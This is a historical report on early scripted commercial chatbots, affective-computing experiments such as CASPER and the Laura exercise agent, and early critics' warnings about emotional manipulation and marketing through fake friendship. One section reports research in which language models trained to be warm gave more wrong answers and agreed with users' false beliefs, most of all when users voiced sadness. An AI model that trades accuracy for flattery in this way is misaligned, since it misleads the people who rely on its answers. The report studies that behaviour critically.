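# What early commercial chatbots and their critics anticipated about today's assistants

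## What were the first commercial chatbots, and how did they work?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in typed text. The best-known ones today run on large language models, which generate their replies word by word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, while companion chatbots are a separate group of products for people who want a friend, partner or confidant. But companies were selling much simpler chatbots long before language models could hold a conversation. Between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, businesses put them on their websites and on instant-messaging networks to answer customers and advertise products. In the same years, researchers in affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s, built computers that detected users' feelings and responded to them.

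Lawyers, psychologists and ethicists warned early on that friendly programs would extract private information, that companies would aim them at children, and that it would be unclear who was responsible when something went wrong. The programs they had in mind look crude now. Today's assistants are far more capable and have far more users, and the evidence on them from 2025 and 2026 is good enough to check the old warnings. How well a warning applies today depends partly on what the early programs could do, so this report begins with how they worked.

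### Websites and buddy lists

The early commercial chatbots all descend from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s that turned a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. Like ELIZA, they followed scripts, matching a user's words to patterns and replying with text that people had written in advance. Companies sold them in two main forms.

One early type of commercial chatbot was the virtual representative, or vRep, which sat on a company's website under a human name and handled sales and customer service. The best-documented vReps came from NativeMinds, a San Francisco firm originally called Neuromedia, and visitors to its own site could talk to one named Nicole. Steeves and Kerr, in *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots*, list some that it built for clients. Katie gave skincare advice to Dove customers, Hank told people about jobs at Coca-Cola, and Anne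 gave pet owners nutritional information and recommended Iams products. InformationWeek's *New Technologies Improve Customer Self-Service* put the starting price of a packaged vRep at $100,000. The package came with several hundred common questions already loaded. The company wrote its own answers and relied on the software to match thousands of differently worded questions to the right one.

The other form was the instant-messaging bot. Users of AOL, MSN or Yahoo's messaging services kept a "buddy list" of contacts and typed to whoever was online, and a bot appeared on that list just as a friend did. The best known was SmarterChild, which the startup ActiveBuddy launched in June 2001 to demonstrate what it could build for paying clients. ActiveBuddy's founders expected people to use it for stock quotes, sports scores and the weather, all of which took longer to find on a web page over a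 dial-up line.

SmarterChild may not have been the first bot of its kind, though its makers liked to suggest it was. When ActiveBuddy, the company behind it, won a patent on the idea in 2002, co-founder Timothy Kay said, "We invented interactive agents." Hobbyists who had been writing their own bots objected, as InternetNews reported in *ActiveBuddy's Patent Win Riles IM Bot Developers*. Gojomo (2002), in *ActiveBuddy Gets Bogus IM Bot Patent*, pointed to a bot-building kit that another company, Activerse, had released in 1998. The safest claim is probably that SmarterChild was the first instant-messaging bot with a mass audience.

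### From message to scripted reply

NativeMinds and ActiveBuddy both patented their methods, so there is a public record of how their chatbots worked. *Methods for creating and editing topics for virtual robots*, by Benson, Tackett and Dillinger, describes NativeMinds' vReps. A vRep's script is a collection of topics, each of which pairs patterns to look for with a reply. People with little or no programming experience could write these topics.

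Their worked example starts with a question a visitor might ask, "What are the markets for Neuromedia products?" The writer types it in, and an authoring tool goes through it word by word. "The" and "for" don't matter, so the writer replaces them with wildcards, which match anything. The writer keeps "markets" and replaces "Neuromedia" and "products" with lists of synonyms. The pattern then also matches "What are the markets for your company's software?", because "your company's" and "software" are on the lists. The writer had to anticipate the synonyms but not that exact sentence.

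When a message comes in, the program runs through its groups of topics in a fixed order. The first group can sort the message by type (a "who" question, a request for a description) and strip off padding such as "tell me about". The program then looks for the best match in the main group. If nothing has produced an answer by then, it runs a last group of default topics, which contains the fallback reply. The program also stores facts about the user, such as a name, in variables that writers can use in later replies. It moves recently used topics to the front of the queue, so that a vague follow-up question is more likely to match the subject under discussion.

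SmarterChild worked on the same principle but relied more on looking up information. *Method and system for interactively responding to instant messaging requests*, Kay and Hoffer's ActiveBuddy patent, describes patterns with slots in them, such as "Who starred in" followed by a gap for a film title. The program searches a film database for whatever fills the gap and puts the result into a reply. If a message is missing something, the program checks the user's stored profile. In the patent's example, a user asks about "the weather" without naming a place. If the profile doesn't include a place either, the program asks for one.

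*SmarterChild* (Hsu, 2025), a history written for the Computer History Museum, gives an example of a clarifying question. When a user asks for information about "Java", SmarterChild might respond, "Do you mean the coffee, the island, or the programming language?" Based on the patent, the exchange would go roughly like this. The program finds a pattern that fits the request and extracts "Java" as the topic. It finds more than one script for that word, so it sends the clarifying question, saves the original request, and adds a temporary pattern, for this user only, that expects an answer. The user types "the island", which matches the temporary pattern, so the program stores the answer and runs the original request again with the gap filled. It then sends the text that a member of ActiveBuddy's content team wrote about the island of Java. If the user asks for a baseball score instead, the program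 discards the temporary pattern and treats the message as a new request.

When a user's message matched nothing in the script, the chatbot replied with a line that a writer had prepared. According to co-founder Robert Hoffer, writing in VentureBeat's *Bots better smarten up fast* (2016), SmarterChild would apologise and ask for clarification, which Hoffer thought "felt like chatting with a buddy". Much of what made SmarterChild popular was this kind of writing. Its content team in New York included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician, who spent a weekend writing comebacks for users who swore at it. People also improved the scripts by hand, at least at NativeMinds, whose patent has someone read transcripts of past conversations, find the places where the script went wrong, and rewrite them.

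### Where matching breaks down

Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, published a conversation with Nicole in 2004, and an article he wrote with Valerie Steeves reprints it with his thoughts at each step. Kerr gives his name, and the program greets him as "Ian". When he asks about vReps, it gives a competent description of the product. But when he asks whether vReps are legal, it tells anyone with a question that might involve the legal department to ask something more specific or send an email. Kerr jokes that Nicole evaded the question as skillfully as the best law students.

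The simplest explanation is that "legal" matched a topic about the company's legal department. Kerr was asking whether the law allows such things, but the program had no topic for that question and could not distinguish the two meanings. After one more question, Kerr began to suspect that the program was simply responding to keywords and decided to test it. When Kerr told the program it was "totally cool", it thanked Kerr and offered more information about NativeMinds. When Kerr said there were no more questions, it replied, "Come on, you have got to have more questions." I would not call that last reply a matching failure, because it fits the message.

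The problem there was that the sales script had no line for letting a customer go. Kerr, now irritated, asked whether Nicole even remembered an earlier question, and the program quoted one about licensing and added Kerr's first name. It needed only two stored variables to appear to remember. Kerr's last challenge was that pattern matching isn't really thinking. Nicole replied, "Another user told me that Thinking was just neurons firing in random directions," and said that surely circuits could do the same. Kerr credited Nicole's programmers for this answer, which seems right, since someone had expected the question and written a witty reply.

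The journalist Beth Cox describes a similar experience in *A Chat with a Virtual Customer Service Rep* (Cox, 2001). Nicole correctly names the company's chief executive and produces a map from Fisherman's Wharf to the office. When Cox asks the price of the software, it suggests contacting a sales rep. "Aren't you a sales rep?" Cox types, and gets the sales department's contact details again. Her sarcastic "Apparently not" triggers a fallback reply saying that the program has no response and is logging the message to a file. Cox was still impressed with the program.

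My favourite failure of this sort belongs to a recipe bot.

ActiveBuddy's tools also powered RecipeBuddie, which promoted Keebler biscuits. The Dr. Dobb's review *Virtual Elves* reports that when its reviewer typed a liking for Turkish food, the bot didn't understand. The reviewer then tried "food from Turkey" and received a recipe for roast turkey with apple-cider glaze. A writer had anticipated the ambiguity of "Java" and prepared a question to resolve it. Nobody had done this for "Turkey", and the program had no other way to tell the country from the bird because it contained only what its writers had typed in.

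### What people did with SmarterChild

ActiveBuddy built an information service, but by Hsu's account the company found that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were simply chatting for fun. It classified this as "inane chat". Hoffer, a co-founder, recalled in VentureBeat's *The trouble with bots* that traffic jumped at 3 p.m. Eastern time, when children on the East Coast got home from school, and again three hours later for the West Coast. He thought they were lonely. The traffic times support his claim that the users were children, but their loneliness was his guess, though Dr. Dobb's adds that the logs held millions of "I love you" messages. Peter Levitan, another co-founder, however, told Motherboard that many conversations sounded like a 16-year-old boy testing the limits.

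How many people were there? The sources disagree, partly because they count different things:

- The chief executive, Steve Klein, speaking in 2002, gave 8 million distinct screen names by that May, more than a million users a week, and well over 4.5 million messages a day. This is in InternetNews' *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*.
- Shawn Carolan, an investor in Apple's later assistant Siri, is Hsu's source for over 17 million users and a billion queries a month at the peak.
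- Hoffer, in 2016, claimed 30 million people with SmarterChild on their buddy lists and "hundreds of millions" of messages a day.
- The UK's data protection regulator, in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Early AI chatbot*, gives over 250,000 users a day at the peak.

Most of the user counts are compatible. A quarter of a million people a day is consistent with a million a week, and many people add a contact and never message it again. The message counts are harder to reconcile. Carolan's billion a month is about 33 million a day, and "hundreds of millions" a day would be at least six times that. Klein's figures deserve the most weight because Klein was running the company at the time, though a chief executive selling bots had reasons to round up. They work out to roughly thirty messages per user per week, which is a lot for a program meant to fetch stock quotes.

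Sources also disagree about when SmarterChild reached each platform. Hsu's account puts it on AOL first, Yahoo later, and MSN only after 2004 because of a bug in that platform. InternetNews reported in 2002 that it was already on all three and would stay on MSN after leaving AOL. The 2002 report is more likely to be right than a recollection from two decades later.

It left AOL in mid-2002 largely because it was too popular. Staff had to monitor it, and it drew more users than the promotional bots ActiveBuddy had built for clients such as *ELLEgirl* magazine. Klein also said that when a product "gets 8 million users, you have a responsibility", which the company, as a software firm, did not want. Microsoft later bought the business, in 2006 according to Hsu and 2007 according to Hoffer, and by Hoffer's account shelved the technology in 2009. The website representatives did no better at first.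 Forrester's *Thinking About Hiring A Virtual Chat Agent?*, from 2009, called the first wave "pretty abysmal" and said it had more or less disappeared before a new one arrived that included Ikea's Anna.

### Replies that nobody wrote

Developers of a language-model assistant start by training a very large mathematical model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), instead of giving it a list of patterns and a stock of finished replies. To answer a message, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is finished. If a user asks about Java, the model can usually determine from the rest of the conversation whether they mean coffee or code, although nobody gave it a rule about the word's three meanings.

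A model with only this first training continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same message and mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. They also use other signals, including automatic checks and ratings from other AI models. But human approval helps shape the assistant's manner, and the model tends to do more of what raters like, whether they like it for good reasons or bad ones.

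Nobody writes a modern assistant's replies in advance, whereas people wrote everything SmarterChild returned. Hsu draws this contrast and argues that SmarterChild therefore would not give false or dangerous answers. That is too generous, because writers make mistakes and a sound reply can go to the wrong question, as in the turkey example. Hoffer describes a "Santa Bot" that Microsoft built on SmarterChild's engine and released in 2007, which produced offensive innuendo about children sitting on Santa's lap. Hoffer called this an editorial mistake and easy to fix. With a scripted bot, someone at the company can find the offending line, ask who approved it and delete it, and a lawyer could read the whole script before launch.

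None of that works for a language model, because there is no line to find. The developer can rewrite the model's general instructions, filter its output or retrain it. Each of these makes a bad reply rarer, but it may still come back in other words. The company has plenty of influence over what the assistant is like, because it chose the training text, the raters and the instructions, but it can't read the replies in advance.

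### How to judge a twenty-year-old warning

This report counts a warning as foresight only if its author published it while the chatbots on sale were scripted, because old predictions can easily seem impressive when they are picked in hindsight. This rule excludes some good warnings, including Hoffer's 2016 argument that bots should use machine learning to understand people but never to decide what to reply. That is a sharp criticism of how assistants now work, but it came about a decade too late. Hoffer's memories are still useful as evidence of what SmarterChild's users did.

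The rule also requires a warning to be right about the mechanism, not just the outcome. Steeves and Kerr described a cycle in which bots log conversations, use the logs to get better at imitating friendship, and so draw out more personal information. If it turned out that people now tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, but mainly because they want help with a medical letter or a divorce, the warning would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. Regulating fake friendship because of that warning would then have missed most of the problem.

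That gives four possible verdicts. A warning is *borne out* if the harm came about as its author described. It is *borne out by another route* if the harm came about but something else caused it. It is *partly borne out* if only some of the harm appeared, or if it reached far fewer people than the author expected. It is *not borne out so far* if the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show the harm, though later evidence might.

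## What did experiments on emotionally responsive computers show?

A few years before teenagers started typing "I love you" to SmarterChild, Rosalind Picard's group at the MIT Media Laboratory had begun to test what happens when a computer reacts to its user's feelings. In a 2000 article, *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard distinguished sensing emotion, which means getting information about the user's mood into the machine, from responding to it, for example by withdrawing an offer of help when the user scowls. A computer can do either without the other. It can log that someone is furious and change nothing, or it can display kind words without sensing how the user feels.

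Most of the group's hardware was for sensing. One student fitted the lab's coffee machine with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and software matched each tap to whichever of 31 states the machine was in, such as "out of milk". Others built glasses that detected a furrowed brow. In the most ambitious test, an algorithm used breathing, pulse, skin conductivity and muscle tension to identify which of eight emotions an actor was expressing. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. But it had learned from 30 days of data on that one actor, and Picard compared it to the early days of speech recognition. The group also asked nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to tell it they were annoyed. Five wanted a button, four wanted something to hit or squeeze, and none chose a camera.

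The work on responding built on research at Stanford by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. Their 1996 book *The Media Equation* argued that people apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even though they know a computer isn't a person. Researchers call this idea "computers as social actors". In Reeves and Nass's experiments, people preferred a computer that flattered them to one that criticised them. They also cooperated more with a computer after experimenters told them they were on a team with it.

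In 2003 Shechtman and Horowitz had people solve a problem through a text chat, telling half of them that their partner was a human and half that it was a computer. Those who believed they had a human partner used over four times as much relationship-building language. The computer's replies contained little friendly talk to respond to, which may account for some of the gap. Still, people seem to respond much less socially when they think no human is there.

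### An apology from the computer

In *Computer Response to User Frustration*, a master's thesis that Picard supervised, Klein (1999) tested whether a computer could comfort someone. Nass read the thesis for MIT, as did Sherry Turkle, the sociologist who became a leading critic of machines that appear to care. Klein complained that software designers try to prevent or fix problems, but neither approach addresses the user's mood once a problem has occurred.

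Klein's program, CASPER, communicated only in text and avoided the word "I". To test it, Klein brought 70 people, nearly all of them MIT students or staff, into the lab to try what they thought was an early version of a web game. They got $10 and a chance at a $100 prize. Klein told them that the game rewarded intelligence more than reflexes, expecting this to motivate people at MIT. For five minutes they steered a character around a maze collecting treasure. For about half, the character froze nine times while the clock kept running, taking up 81 of the 300 seconds, and the freezes came more often towards the end. A fake browser message made this look like a slow network, though the game was running on their own computer.

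The computer then asked each person about the game, using one of three sets of questions. One set ignored feelings. Another let people vent by asking what had gone wrong and how they felt about it, and then moved on. CASPER asked mostly the same questions as the venting version but used the person's frustration rating to choose a reply. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999), a two-page summary of the experiment, gives the wording. Someone who gave a high rating might read, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." CASPER asked if that was about right and let the person correct it. It then offered a line of empathy and an apology from "this computer" for "giving you a crummy experience". The researchers made all three sets of questions equally chatty, so that friendliness alone would not explain any difference.

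Finally, everyone played the game again, with no freezes and no prize. They had to play for three minutes and could then quit or continue for up to 20. Klein had deliberately made the game dull, and measured how long people kept playing. The reasoning was that people who are still angry with someone will keep their next conversation with that person short.

Average time on the second game, in seconds:

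| Questions after the first game | First game ran smoothly | First game froze |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored feelings | 484 | 698 |
| Let people vent | 454 | 540 |
| CASPER's sympathy | 703 | 968 |

CASPER's groups stayed longest in both columns. The published test of the difference between the three sets of questions is F(2,64) = 8.00, p < .01. F compares the differences between the groups' averages with the variation within each group. The p-value means that chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred if the questions made no difference. The thesis's appendix gives 9.20 for this test and 8.00 for the effect of the freezes, so the two figures seem to be swapped in the main text, but both results are significant. Venting did no better than the questions that ignored feelings, and on average did slightly worse.

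### What does longer play prove?

Klein and colleagues concluded that the sympathy had relieved people's frustration. They had some good arguments. Nobody reported feeling worse after the questions, CASPER never mentioned the second game, and people who are still angry at a program have little reason to spend sixteen minutes playing a boring game with it.

But in the exit questionnaire, the three groups did not differ significantly in how frustrated they remembered being after the questions, or in how much better they thought the questions had made them feel. Klein replied that self-reports are unreliable and behaviour is stronger evidence. That is generally fair, but the thesis relies on the same questionnaire to show that the freezes had frustrated people.

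The behaviour is ambiguous too. People who had experienced the freezes played the second game for longer than people who hadn't, 735 seconds against 545. Klein attributed this to a "rebound effect", in which the second game felt like an improvement on the first. That is plausible, but if a worse experience can lead to longer play, playing time is a poor measure of how calm someone is. Sympathy increased playing time by roughly 350 seconds for people who had experienced the freezes and 230 for people who hadn't, and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. If sympathy worked by removing frustration, it should have worked best on the most frustrated people. Klein could answer that the game was annoying enough to frustrate almost everyone a little.

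The experiment shows that a few lines of scripted sympathy kept people at a tedious program for several minutes longer. They may have stayed because they felt better or, as Reeves and Nass's work would suggest, because they were returning a courtesy to a computer that had apologised.

Klein saw both commercial uses and dangers in CASPER. One chapter recommends it to industry as a cheap way to make customers like a product after it fails, and imagines Microsoft shipping an apologetic agent with its repairs to Windows NT. The next chapter warns that such a program could act as "computational Prozac". Someone who is angry about a bad product may confront the company and demand a refund, so a program that soothes that anger helps the manufacturer at the customer's expense. Klein thought politicians might be tempted to use it on angry voters, and worried that toys with this ability might keep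 children from learning to manage their own feelings. Klein was also troubled that the people in the experiment did not seem to notice that the program was affecting their emotions.

Klein's main reassurance was that customers would realise what was happening, because a company that kept apologising and never fixed anything would get a reputation for it. But Klein conceded that better agents might delay that realisation almost indefinitely.

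A visitor who worked at a large computer company had told Picard about similar research there, which found that customers who had a problem and got good support were more likely to buy the brand again than customers who never had a problem. Picard called both sets of findings "disturbing", because companies already tended to rush out products that were barely 80% debugged. Like Klein, Picard expected sympathy to lose its effect if no help followed. It might keep working, though, if the program played the part of a friend, whose job was to be supportive and not to fix anything.

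Picard did not expect this "virtual friend" technology to be ready for sale soon. SmarterChild came out the following year, and many of its users treated it as a friend.

### A month with Laura

CASPER's users interacted with it only once, for about five minutes, too briefly to show much about a relationship. Picard later worked on a much longer test at MIT, of a relational agent called Laura. This animated exercise adviser was part of a system named FitTrack, which people used on their home computers for about ten minutes a day over 30 days. Laura spoke only scripted lines, in a synthetic voice, and users replied by choosing phrases from a menu.

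The researchers recruited 101 people, 89 of whom finished the month, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone recorded their activity, wore a pedometer and could read material about exercise. The first group had no other support. The second also talked to a businesslike Laura about goals and obstacles. The third talked to a friendly Laura who gave the same exercise advice but also made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy, referred to earlier conversations and often appeared to move closer to the user.

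The friendly version made people more attached to Laura. Its users rated their liking for Laura at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for users of the businesslike version, and scored higher on a standard questionnaire about the bond between therapist and client. At the last session, the menu offered users a plain "Bye" or a sentimental line telling Laura to take care and saying they would miss it. In the friendly group, 69% chose the sentimental line, compared with 35% in the other group. Three people, all from the friendly group, begged the researchers to leave the system running.

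Friendliness had no detectable effect on exercise. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards, and two weeks later 63% of those who completed the study were no more active than when they started. Among the people who had been least active, those with either version of Laura exercised for at least half an hour on 5.7 days of the final week, against 3.4 days for those without it. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers singled out these people only after learning that many participants were already exercising enough. The two versions of Laura did about equally well, which suggests that the daily check-in was what helped.

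The groups were too small to be sure, but in both MIT experiments warmth clearly made people want to stay with the program, and there was little evidence that it helped them in other ways. That result could suit a company that earns money from the time people spend with its product.

Laura's script also limited the relationship. Most interviewees found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, and a few said this made them less keen to exercise. By the end, one person could predict some of Laura's replies. A language model isn't limited to scripted lines, so a companion chatbot built on one can hold people's interest far longer.

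The researchers warned that relational agents might replace human ties, and that an agent that had earned someone's trust would be a more powerful marketing tool than ordinary advertising. They also asked whether it was right to build a machine that only pretends to care. One participant didn't know whether Laura cared and didn't much mind, saying "it worked for me and I'm happy."

### Asking permission to sense a feeling

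Picard's general rule was that this technology should serve users' needs and stay under their control. Klein, Moon and Picard even mentioned "possibilities for misuse or abuse" in the abstract of their 2002 journal article on CASPER. Picard's group tried to turn her general rule into something designers could use for sensing.

In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard argued that any emotion-sensing product contains its designer's moral decisions, such as which feelings to detect and who gets to see the results. They concluded that designers should disclose those decisions and be able to justify them to each user. They based this on contractualism, the theory that grounds right and wrong in principles people could agree on. Their concerns extended beyond products such as music players. The US military's research agency had recently asked for technology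 to recognise emotional states and detect "criminal intent", with an emphasis on methods that worked without people's knowledge or consent.

In an online survey, people imagined using a music or news service that detected their emotions through a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse, then recommended things to match. Some read a contract stating what the system measured, what the data was for and who could see it. Of 125 responses, 64 were complete and usable, 33 without the contract and 31 with it. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), the average was 2.6 without the contract and 3.4 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were on the "invaded" side of the midpoint. The contract made no significant difference to whether people said they would use the system.

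The survey was a fairly generous test of the contract, because participants had to imagine that they had used the system for a month and found that it did exactly what the contract promised. Real users can't easily check that, and a privacy notice from a company they don't trust would presumably reassure them less.

The European Union has since dealt with part of this problem through its AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools and universities, except for medical and safety uses. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Employers can't get round it by having staff consent, even in a well-written contract.

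But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. That describes the devices in Picard's lab quite well. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot that detects sadness from typed words.

### Warmth without sensors

Typed words turned out to be the main way users convey emotion to computers. ChatGPT can produce a sympathetic reply without special glasses or a special mouse because people tell it that they are upset. Language-model assistants do the responding that Picard's programme called for with almost none of the sensing, and developers now deliberately train them to have a warm manner.

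In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) at the Oxford Internet Institute tested how such training affects a model's answers. They rewrote about 3,700 replies from real conversations between people and chatbots to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, further on the rewritten replies, and compared the warm models with the originals on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

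The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four kinds of question. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness to the question, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, because the warm models were more likely to go along with the mistake, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the work, most models correctly reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might start by calling it an interesting response.

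To test whether the warmth or the extra training itself had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not notice the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had an effect similar to warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

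In April 2026 *Nature* published the study under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The "can" is justified, because the researchers did their own retraining on models that are now old, and a company that trains for warmth can train for accuracy at the same time. The results show a loss of accuracy that developers have to work against, but they don't measure how often today's assistants get things wrong. The press release (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) is less precise and describes warmer chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". The paper reports an increase of up to 30 percentage points in the error rate, and that maximum is several times the average increase on plain questions.

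CASPER could not have had this problem because its sympathy was a separate piece of text. Klein could add an apology to the script without changing anything else on the screen. In a language model, the same process generates the comfort and the facts, so training that changes one can change the other. Klein had warned that a machine might soothe people in ways that worked against their interests, and had in mind a company that wanted fewer complaints. In laboratory tests, the Oxford models did something close to this without anyone intending it, and they did it most when the user was sad.

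## Did friendly chatbots become a way to sell and persuade?

ActiveBuddy, the company behind SmarterChild, always meant its bots' friendliness to serve its clients, and its executives told advertisers so. They began their pitch by noting that people hated spam. Chief executive Steve Klein promised a "fully opt-in, pull model" in which users would add the bot to a buddy list, start every conversation themselves, and see the sponsor's message along the way.

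Friendship was supposed to make the bots more persuasive. Steeves and Kerr quote a description of the goal, which was for the bots to become "actual friends of the people that interact with them". A product tip from a bot would then count as much as a friend's advice to buy a Volvo.

### Selling through the buddy list

ActiveBuddy's first paying client was Capitol Records, which wanted to promote Radiohead's album *Amnesiac* in June 2001. The A.V. Club's *The oral history of Radiohead's GooglyMinotaur, a chatbot ahead of its time* describes how the bot's makers reused much of SmarterChild's material, including its hangman game, and added answers about the band. Capitol's staff read through the replies before launch. By the time the bot retired in March 2002, it had sent about 60 million messages to nearly a million people, according to former Capitol employees. Pat Guiney, who wrote many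 of its replies, thought people kept coming back because it didn't turn every conversation into an advertisement for the album.

ELLEgirlBuddy, launched in February 2002 for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*, had a more elaborate persona. It was a fictional redheaded 16-year-old who lived in San Francisco with two parents and an older brother. It had a favourite colour (periwinkle), a crush on a kickboxing instructor and worries about body image, which made it seem like someone a teenager could confide in. Now and then it suggested reading the magazine. In one message that Steeves and Kerr reproduce, it also said it often used Gap T-shirts because they were easy to shrink and decorate with ribbon. Readers couldn't tell whether Gap had paid for the mention.

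The publisher announced its first results a month after launch, in *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002). Traffic to the magazine's website was 83% higher in February than in January, although the bot was live for only the last ten days of February. The magazine got 50% more subscriptions in the first two weeks of March than in all of February. Judy Koutsky, who oversaw the site, credited the bot's personality and said that teens who used it "are also talking to a friend". The publisher gave no underlying numbers, so outsiders could not work out how much money the bot brought in.

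Other advertisers also sponsored ELLEgirlBuddy. According to ClickZ's *IM*, a column for marketers, 10% to 13% of people shown these advertisers' links clicked on them.

Keebler, the biscuit company, ran a more informative test. It paid for SmarterChild to show a link to a Cheez-It sweepstakes whenever someone asked about American football. Naraine reported in *Keebler Catches IM Marketing Fever* that 6.5% of 120,000 showings led to a click. ActiveBuddy's spokesperson said this was more than three times what Cheez-It usually got from email. But when Keebler extended the promotion, the rate fell to 3%, according to Dr. Dobb's. That was only slightly above the 2.5% that the spokesperson had given as the industry average for emails to brokered lists. The telephone company Sprint bought similar links on AgentBaseball, a bot for baseball scores, but Naraine gives no result for them.

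The Cheez-It link reached people who had just asked about football, much as a search engine shows an advertisement that matches the search, so it had little to do with friendship.

Keebler went on to build RecipeBuddie, the bot that confused the country Turkey with the food. MarketingSherpa's *Kellogg's Tests Instant Messaging RecipeBuddie to Drive Consumer Brand Interaction Online* (2003) reports that six brands pooled almost all their online budgets for the year to pay for it. The team wrote more than 2,000 answers for its character and gave her a biography (35, married, two children, two pets, a yellow kitchen). They wanted sponsors' links to look different from the character's conversation, and tried inserting one every three to five messages. In practice the difference could be small. When the Dr. Dobb's reviewer got a recipe for a falafel sandwich, a plug for Keebler's vanilla wafers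 followed a second later in the same window.

More than half of RecipeBuddie's users came back each month, compared with 10% to 15% for other packaged-food sites, by the marketing manager's estimate. Over 100,000 people had typed "Thank you" or "I love you" to it. The campaign's success worried the manager, who expected branded buddies to clutter the web within two years.

### Why the business didn't pay

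The clutter never arrived, because ActiveBuddy couldn't make enough money from its popularity. Timothy Kay, the co-founder who built the technology, told The A.V. Club that marketing bots "never really paid the bills". Advertising on SmarterChild didn't make up the shortfall. Even at a dollar a click, the Cheez-It test would have earned less than $8,000.

Charging users was less successful. SmarterChild had launched free on AOL's network under a one-year deal, but after the dot-com crash AOL wanted to be paid too. When AOL wouldn't extend the deal, ActiveBuddy took the bot down. Kathy Englar, the company's director of product marketing, told Dr. Dobb's that they withdrew it because it had become more popular than their clients' bots. The two reasons may both be true. ActiveBuddy then brought it back for $10 a year. Kay remembers about 20 people subscribing, and the company refunded them.

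The managers also disagreed about the company's direction. Robert Hoffer, another co-founder, wanted to keep adding users and find a business model once it had a few hundred million. Others wanted to sell the technology. Kay proposed splitting the firm in two, but the board refused.

Customer service was ActiveBuddy's best business. The cable company Comcast paid well for a bot on its support site but wouldn't let ActiveBuddy advertise the deal, which made it hard to find the next customer. By then ActiveBuddy was calling itself Colloquis, as Hsu notes. Microsoft bought it in 2006, for $50 million according to Hoffer, who complains that the first thing Microsoft did was remove SmarterChild's personality.

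The friendly bots attracted huge audiences, but the companies that reliably paid wanted help with their customers' questions. That doesn't prove the friendly bots failed to sell anything, because the published results contain almost nothing on purchases, and record labels and food brands may have got good value from bots that cost them little. But ActiveBuddy's finances are a reason to doubt that it had found an unusually powerful way to persuade people.

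### The critics' case

Critics worried about what would happen if the technique did work. B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist who had run experiments with Clifford Nass on how people respond to flattery from computers, founded the study of "persuasive technology", meaning computers designed to change what people think or do. Fogg was mostly enthusiastic about it, but his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* also listed the advantages computers have over human persuaders. A program can keep asking without getting tired, and it controls how the user can respond. It can also play on people's emotions while having none itself, so it won't give up out of embarrassment or pity as a salesperson might.

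Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander had already proposed eight rules for designers in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999). Under these rules, designers are responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, and they must not misinform people to persuade them. They should also disclose their motives and methods, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander thought the most important rule was the "golden rule of persuasion", that designers should never try to persuade people of something the designers themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of.

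The golden rule is easier to pass than it looks, because people who publish a magazine for teenagers may not mind if someone talks them into buying a magazine. ELLEgirlBuddy does worse under the disclosure rule, since its users could easily miss that its warmth had a purpose.

Ian Kerr made the most detailed legal argument in a 2004 article called *Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce*. In a summary on his website (*Journal Articles*), he says that companies can use artificial intelligence to "create the illusion of friendship", sometimes to misdirect consumers. Kate Darling reviewed the article for Jotwell's memorial collection, *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*. She highlights his claim that companies can exploit the resulting trust in ways that go beyond what lawyers meant by misrepresentation, undue influence or breach of privacy.

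Misrepresentation requires a false statement that leads someone into a contract. Suppose ELLEgirlBuddy chats about kickboxing for a week and then recommends the magazine. Its claim to like kickboxing is false, but everything it types about the magazine may be true. Undue influence applies when one person has so much power over another, often through a relationship of trust, that the other's decision isn't really free. Courts developed it for people such as guardians and religious advisers, but a teenager can close a chat window at any time. ActiveBuddy could also answer either charge by pointing out that the user started the conversation. Steeves and Kerr anticipated this defence and found it unconvincing, because people can't meaningfully agree to a sales technique they don't know about.

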